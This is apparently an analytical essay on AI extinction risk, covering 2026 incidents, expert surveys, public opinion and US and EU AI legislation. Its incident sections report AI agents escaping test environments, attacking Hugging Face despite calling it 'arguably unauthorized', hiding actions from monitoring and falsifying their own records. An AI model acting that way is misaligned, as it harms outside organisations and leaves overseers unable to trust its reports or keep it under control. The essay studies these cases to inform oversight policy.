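### The calls for a slower pace

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September, eight days before the next escape at OpenAI. He warned that in six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that misbehaved in the same way could be "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

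Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

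AI company employees also asked for a slowdown, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They often own shares that gain value when their employer grows, so their request deserves some weight. The letter is evidence of what insiders fear, but it can't establish that they are right.

Altman's and Musk's agreement with Amodei has not produced a common speed limit. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its one lasting change was to have its most advanced models practise on stored web pages instead of the live internet during training, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws.

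Outside scrutiny has increased. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. The programme partly delivers what Altman promised, but Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance and that OpenAI can withhold material.

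### Lost control or ordinary security failures

The case that developers are losing control rests partly on what agents wrote while they worked. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal was still to find a solution. Agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

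Training seems to have made this behaviour worse. OpenAI found that probing of its systems and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded the probing. Better network security could have contained the agents, but it wouldn't have changed what they were inclined to do. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

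Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI fit that description when it resumed cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. This behavior doesn't establish that competition was the reason, since engineers also underestimate problems when they face no competition.

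People who see these incidents as ordinary security failures can point to the familiar problems that helped the agents get out, such as shared passwords, misconfigured networks and dismissed alarms, although the OpenAI agents also found previously unknown software flaws. The models were also running without the protections in public products. When OpenAI repeated the cyber test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic found no sign in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

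California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* partly supports this reading, since it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But a foreseeable accident is a better argument for regulation than a freak one, because a rule can require companies to take the precautions they skipped.

This reading is weakest in its claim that the companies noticed and corrected their failures. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew about it. Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI's news, and OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review that followed the same attack. Monitoring had improved by September. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in.

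Both readings are partly right. Ordinary security failures explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that some recognised as unauthorised. The Medicare case is also hard to blame on a hacking test. The evidence about competition is more limited and comes mostly from Anthropic's revised pledge, which made pausing depend on its rivals.

### How far the incidents bear on extinction

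The incidents are only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Nobody is known to have died, and the reported damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test or answer a question, and many of those attacking Hugging Face stopped when their test runs ended on 12 July. An AI takeover would require systems that pursue a goal for much longer, survive attempts to shut them down and defeat people trying to stop them, and none of these agents did anything close to that.

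The Hugging Face agents showed some behaviour that arguments about takeover had predicted. They got around restrictions to finish a task, gathered access that might be useful later, cooperated without permission and tried to hide evidence. They did this on a real network, and their developer took more than a week to notice the attack. Before July, a sceptic could say that AI systems did such things only in contrived experiments.

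How much these incidents should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how likely they thought such incidents were with and without that danger. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10%. If incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 18%. If they are only 20% more likely, it should rise to about 12%. The second figure seems more reasonable to anyone who thinks careless testing would produce such break-ins in either world.

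Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more pessimistic. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Her worry would be justified if future agents became much better at falsifying their records, because developers would then see fewer incidents even as the danger grew. Amodei's botnet warning can be tested sooner, since the six to 12 months he gave will end between March and September 2027, but the disaster he described would be catastrophic rather than existential.

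### What a reporting rule would have changed

If a law had required developers to tell victims and a regulator within 72 hours of discovering a break-in, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. A proper contact point would also have kept the warning out of a public inbox. But OpenAI would still have taken weeks to discover the breach. The law would have changed little in the other two cases, since Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach in about three days and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

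A rule that also covered agents escaping their test environments could have mattered much more. OpenAI would have had to report the 27 June alarm by 30 June, 11 days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Writing the report might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the message board, and a regulator might have asked why the test was still running. Neither outcome is certain, because the staff who investigated the alarm had seen the same facts and let the test continue.

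Compulsory reporting would also give the government a fuller count. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework that promised openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Two months later, if California's figures are right, the public knew about only around a third of OpenAI's losses of control. The rule would need a threshold, because a small agency could easily miss the important reports among tens of thousands.

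OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Incident reports are most useful when someone independent can investigate them, as aviation investigators do after a crash. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded the earlier training incidents and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say they noted anything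 important that OpenAI removed. They also admit that in some drafting and redaction decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting them in, a concern that investigators with a legal right of entry wouldn't have.

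## Surveys and forecasts of the risk, and what voters want

Most estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction come from asking people for a number. The typical AI researcher says 5% or 10%, the typical skilled forecaster has said less than 1%, and some employees of AI companies say 50% or more. The answers differ partly because the questions have different deadlines and only some count outcomes short of extinction.

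### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect. The survey gave extinction as an example of such an effect.

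The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

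Some respondents were asked instead about people losing control of advanced AI, and their median was 10%, higher than for the general question. This is logically inconsistent, since loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome and can't be likelier than all the ways together. Naming a mechanism probably makes the danger easier to picture. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a third version, which asked only about the next 100 years. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

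AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate the break-ins of that summer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median on the same main question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The doubled median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people like round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% straight to 10%. The mean rose by only two points. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces figures showing that researchers remain far apart, with a quarter putting the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.

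Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. If everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk below 10%, only 4% of those invited would put it at 10% or more. Nothing suggests a bias anywhere near that large. AI Impacts has tried to limit it by telling people little about the questions in advance. In its *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have made the survey's methods look weaker than they are. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

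Another complaint, made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that the survey question puts the idea of extinction into people's heads. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. The two findings are compatible, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes. But the 3% is a reason not to describe the field as preoccupied with extinction.

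Researchers who accept a sizeable risk disagree about whether to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the latest round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for more safety research was broader, at 72%.

A newer poll, which Cybernews ran in October 2026, found more support for slowing down, at almost 40%, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It covered only 103 researchers, so its margin of error is at least nine points, and it can't show whether the summer's incidents changed anyone's mind.

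### Superforecasters against domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events in many fields. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so humans permanently losing power to machines didn't count. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and mostly failed.

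Each group may be biased. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, where assuming that little will change is usually right.

That assumption held up poorly on AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results in July 2025. The specialists were closer but still far off. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

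AI Impacts' respondents have also tended to expect progress too late. In 2016 they thought AI would write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so in 2022. Their forecast that AI would drive trucks by 2027 looks less pessimistic. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. A forecast that keeps moving in one direction as new evidence arrives was probably biased to begin with. The dates also depend on wording. In the latest round, AI Impacts also asked when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the answer was 2098.

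In the institute's newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, estimates of AI's speed and its danger are connected, though misjudging one isn't the same as misjudging the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face attack, on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. These are the median expert's figures.

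| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% raises the risk to 6%. So if forecasters keep underestimating how fast AI improves, their overall risk estimates are probably also too low, even if their estimate for each scenario is right.

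Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. This is some of the better survey evidence for pacing. But the scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it progresses. AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work in the rapid scenario, while it only assists them in the slow one. A government that delayed the same systems by a few years might therefore not get the whole eight-point reduction.

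Forecasts depend even more on the definition of a disaster than on the scenario. The same panel also estimated the chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and here the superforecasters gave a higher figure (70%) than the experts (62%). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion, about a third of one per cent of America's annual output, was enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates are almost no guide to the risk of extinction.

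### Estimates from inside the companies

Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. This was not an estimate of extinction, though people often quote it as one. Evan Hubinger, who works for Amodei at Anthropic and leads research on controlling future systems, put the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high".

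Some estimates are much higher. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Yann LeCun, who used to run AI research at Meta, puts it at less than 0.01%.

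These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% over a decade works out to about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year. The definitions of the risk also differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, but that was his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future soon after building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

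Insiders deserve a hearing because they see models before the public does, but they are a skewed group. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit. Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative and over-represents safety staff, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

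Asking chatbots instead gives a false impression of consensus. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models are probably repeating published opinion, so their agreement adds very little evidence beyond it.

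### What a probability does to policy

Jones's rule is to run a dangerous AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. It gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter, but it needs a yearly hazard rate, and the surveys give only a total. A yearly rate can be calculated by assuming that a survey's figure covers the next 40 years and that the danger is the same in each of them. The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so its answers don't establish either assumption.

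A 5% risk over 40 years is a hazard rate δ of −ln(0.95)/40, or 0.128% a year. With growth g of 10%, g/δ is 78. At a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. The planner stops when this value equals g/δ, which happens when c reaches 79/7, or 11.3. At 10% growth that takes ln(11.3)/0.1, or 24 years, and the accumulated risk is 1 − e^(−0.00128 × 24), about 3%.

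For a 25% risk, δ is 0.72% a year and g/δ is 13.9. The planner stops after about eight years, when consumption has grown 2.1-fold and the total risk has reached about 5%.

| Risk over 40 years | Yearly hazard | AI-driven growth allowed | Total risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.13% | 24 years | 3% |
| 10% | 0.26% | 17 years | 4% |
| 25% | 0.72% | 8 years | 5% |
| 50% | 1.73% | None | 0% |

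The planner accepts less total risk at 5% than at 25% because 24 years of growth makes people so rich that they have little more to gain. Irving's coin-toss risk, spread over 40 years, narrowly misses the cutoff, so the planner leaves the AI off.

The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time matters as much as the total. If the whole 25% fell in the first ten years, the hazard would be 2.9% a year and the planner would never start using AI. If the first 20 years were safe and all the danger came afterwards, the planner would take the 20 years of growth and then stop. The survey didn't cover the timing of the risk, so the same answer supports zero, eight or 20 years of AI, depending on the timing assumed.

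The total risk also affects how much delay a smaller policy is worth. If the future is discounted at 3% a year, a safety rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth about two months of delay when the risk is 5%, and about 13 months when it is 25%. A reader of Hanania's essay commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by orders of magnitude. That's right about the direction of policy, but not about how much delay or expense a government should accept.

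### Whether governments should use these numbers at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can usually rely on past frequencies, as insurers do with house fires, or on a tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments need a stronger justification than that to restrict what people may do.

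They also point out that nobody can check who is good at forecasting extinction. If one forecaster gives 1% and another 5% to each of several hundred unrelated disasters, the results will eventually show which of them is closer. There is no such set of cases for extinction, and a forecaster with a good record on elections may not be good at predicting it. Some experts also doubt that the risk can be estimated. In a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and others said that too little is known for any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

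A government that won't put a number on the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. In Jones's spending model, the first dollar of safety spending is worthwhile if the risk is above roughly a third of one per cent. A government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk is lower than that, or as if money can't reduce it.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as stronger defences against hacking. I think this works for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, which is easy to justify whether the risk is 1% or 20%. It works much less well for a year-long pause or a ban, which would be a terrible idea if the risk is low and possibly an urgent one if it is high. To decide on those, a government has to judge roughly how large the danger is.

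Low forecasts are also a poor argument for deregulation because, as another of Hanania's readers argued, forecasters may be assuming that governments will act. If so, deregulation would remove one of the reasons the forecasts are low. Answers from the institute's panel partly support the reader's point. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

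### What the public says about speed and safety

Americans are more worried about AI than AI experts are. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, Portfolio reports. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast", according to Associated Press. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

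Opinion is similar elsewhere. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing to build more powerful models for their benefits. Pausing led clearly in every country, with 45% to 51% support against 31% to 40% for continuing, but it fell short of a majority in most of them.

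In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet the median member of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 35% chance to an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The samples differ and the YouGov question had no deadline, but it's hard to believe that most Americans literally expect AI to kill everyone, and those who answered "somewhat likely" probably meant something closer to saying that AI worries them.

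Support for slowing down AI also depends on the alternative the question presents. In the Politico poll, Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, but nearly half of them also thought that the United States mustn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

### The exit polls and the data centres

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC News's exit poll for the election of 3 November 2026 called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a "major" factor. A larger share, 76%, would oppose a new data centre in their community. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the first question was about "AI and data centers". Under that broader wording, a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid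 of extinction would give the same answer.

The 56% is a weak mandate for any particular AI policy, though Lau and colleagues read it as a mandate to address AI policy. Voters can call several things a major factor, and in the same poll 60% said that supporting or opposing Trump was a reason for their vote. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that when NBC asked for the most important issue facing the country, 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy, though AI wasn't among the six options. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

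The local ballots were more decisive. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures to restrict data centres and went against the industry on all but one, in North Dakota, according to a count cited by Free Press Journal. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cautions in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Even so, these votes are stronger evidence than a poll because they had consequences for the people casting them.

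### What voters want and what would serve them

These results count against deregulation, but they don't show support for putting extinction risk first. Voters rejected faster permits for power and data centres more firmly than anything else, mostly because of electricity prices, jobs and the local environment, even though this part of the deregulators' programme has one of the better economic cases. A data-centre moratorium in Ohio might spare nearby residents some noise and higher bills, but it wouldn't make anyone test a model, and the company may build somewhere else. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

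Voters are entitled to decide how much danger they will accept for how much benefit, since the choice concerns their own lives and AI researchers can't make it for them. They are less able to judge which rule would reduce the danger. The public seems to underestimate how quickly AI will advance. In the institute's panel, it expected less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio. People who expect slow progress may want rules against harms they can already see and have little interest in rules for systems that don't exist yet.

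They may also dislike the results if they get what they ask for. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A broad slowdown could delay better versions of tools they like, along with any medical advances, and asking people only whether AI is moving "too fast" doesn't reveal how much of that they would give up. Under Gan's mildest workable plan for a pause, customers would lose about half of the value they would get from AI over two years. Legislators would learn much more from a poll in which people weighed that loss against a stated reduction in the risk of catastrophe than from another question about speed.

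## Laws that cut some rules and add others

Legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to loosen some AI rules while tightening others. Most of their laws are too new to have had measurable effects, and the most ambitious American attempt, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. But the texts show where the two aims are compatible and where lawmakers had to choose between them.

### The FRONTIER Act from June to July

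The bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Both the safety requirements and the limits on states would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Another deregulatory provision ordered a review of federal rules that burden AI infrastructure, including energy, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

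The sponsors then divided the draft among House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety rules went to Energy and Commerce as the FRONTIER Act. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

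| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
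| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need a safety plan or an auditor. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophes, because a laboratory can lose control of a model it has never sold.

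Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own plan. The licensed verifier also judges whether the plan is good enough. The Commerce Department would set minimum contents for every plan. The last two provisions address the worry that companies will write plans that commit them to nothing.

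### A cost-benefit test for catastrophe

A company meets the verifier's standard if its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk is a version of the question philosophers and economists have been arguing about.

Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model easily passes the test, which compares total benefits with total risk. Now suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 billion in expected damage, but the company could pass without it. A much better test would compare each safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents.

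The same test becomes extremely strict if the verifier counts the risk of extinction. At the usual value of a life, the death of every American would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so a model with $300 billion in benefits would fail if it had more than about a 0.009% chance of causing that loss. Forecasts of that chance range from less than 0.01% to 70%. A verifier could therefore pass or fail almost any frontier model by choosing which forecast to use.

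Victims couldn't sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection should encourage firms to enter a market that barely exists, but the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

Most violations would cost a developer up to $1 million a day. A full year at the maximum would total $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. The bill's emergency powers are much more threatening to developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

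In return, companies would get some protection, because no federal official except the Secretary, not even the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would reduce the danger of a government using safety as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes. But if the Secretary wrongly decided that a model was safe, nobody else in the federal government could restrict it on that ground.

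### What the states would lose

The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), it targets frontier safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those on fraud and privacy.

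This clause covers much less than the June draft but has no expiry date. Its narrower scope won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had attacked the June version, supported the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The wording could lead to disputes in court. "New" might mean only obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, which would leave California's existing statute in force, contrary to the sponsors' intention. A state could also arguably forbid a model altogether but not require its developer to have it audited, because a ban on training isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. But a court might well find that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

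A more immediate problem is timing, because the bill would block state laws without a similar delay for its own requirements. Companies would have up to a year to publish their plans, and the largest wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one. Capitol Releases reports that the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

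Trahan's November outline would switch to floor preemption. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These additions would make the bill address fears that AI could cause human extinction more directly.

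Floor preemption, which overrides only state rules weaker than the federal one, gives developers very little. A company that follows a strict federal rule usually satisfies a weaker state rule as well, so removing the weaker one mostly saves paperwork. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective. If one state gives companies 15 days to report a wide range of incidents and the federal law gives them 72 hours to report a narrower range, neither is obviously more protective.

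Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety plan, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may weaken the plan if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

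Its incident-reporting rule probably would not have applied to much of what happened in the summer of 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and none of the known break-ins did. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The records that OpenAI's agents falsified might qualify, though OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they do.

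The FRONTIER Act omits the injury requirement in California's law, so replacing that law with the federal one would improve safety on this point. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and companies would argue over what the term means.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor negotiated changes to it, and it now closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

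California's law is therefore the only one with nearly a full year's record. It didn't prevent the break-ins, and AI capability has kept improving at about the same pace. That continued improvement is some evidence against predictions that disclosure rules would cripple the industry, but it doesn't prove that the law did no harm. The break-ins don't prove that the law was useless either, since nobody knows what developers would have done without it. The benefits of the New York and Illinois laws and of everything in the FRONTIER Act are still only expected.

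### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado and the EU both loosened rules on the use of AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a notice-based law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. Weaker protection against discrimination may harm some job applicants and borrowers. Nobody has observed any economic benefit from the change, because the 2024 act never took effect.

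The EU comes closer to pursuing both aims at once. Its July 2026 amendments postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. But in August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

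The strictest of these rules apply to models that could cause "systemic" harm. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about four times the yearly maximum for a single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rules.

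In a single summer, the EU gave European businesses that use AI a delay of 12 to 16 months and made enforcement stricter for the companies building the most powerful models. This shows that a government can legislate for both priorities at once, but it's too early to know whether adoption will rise or whether the Commission will enforce its rules firmly.

### Which policies conflict

The table sorts policies by their effect on the two aims, counting deregulation as useful when it brings AI's benefits sooner.

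| Effect | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Helps both | Protecting models from theft; quicker approval of vaccines and medical AI; one federal incident report that every state accepts; a well-staffed testing agency |
| Helps one at little cost to the other | Lighter paperwork for AI in hiring; protection for whistleblowers; outside audits of a few developers |
| Trades one against the other | Pacing; licences to train or release models; limits on open models; a ban on superintelligence |
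| Serves neither | Duplicate reports in different formats; safety plans with no minimum contents; local data-centre bans that only move construction elsewhere |

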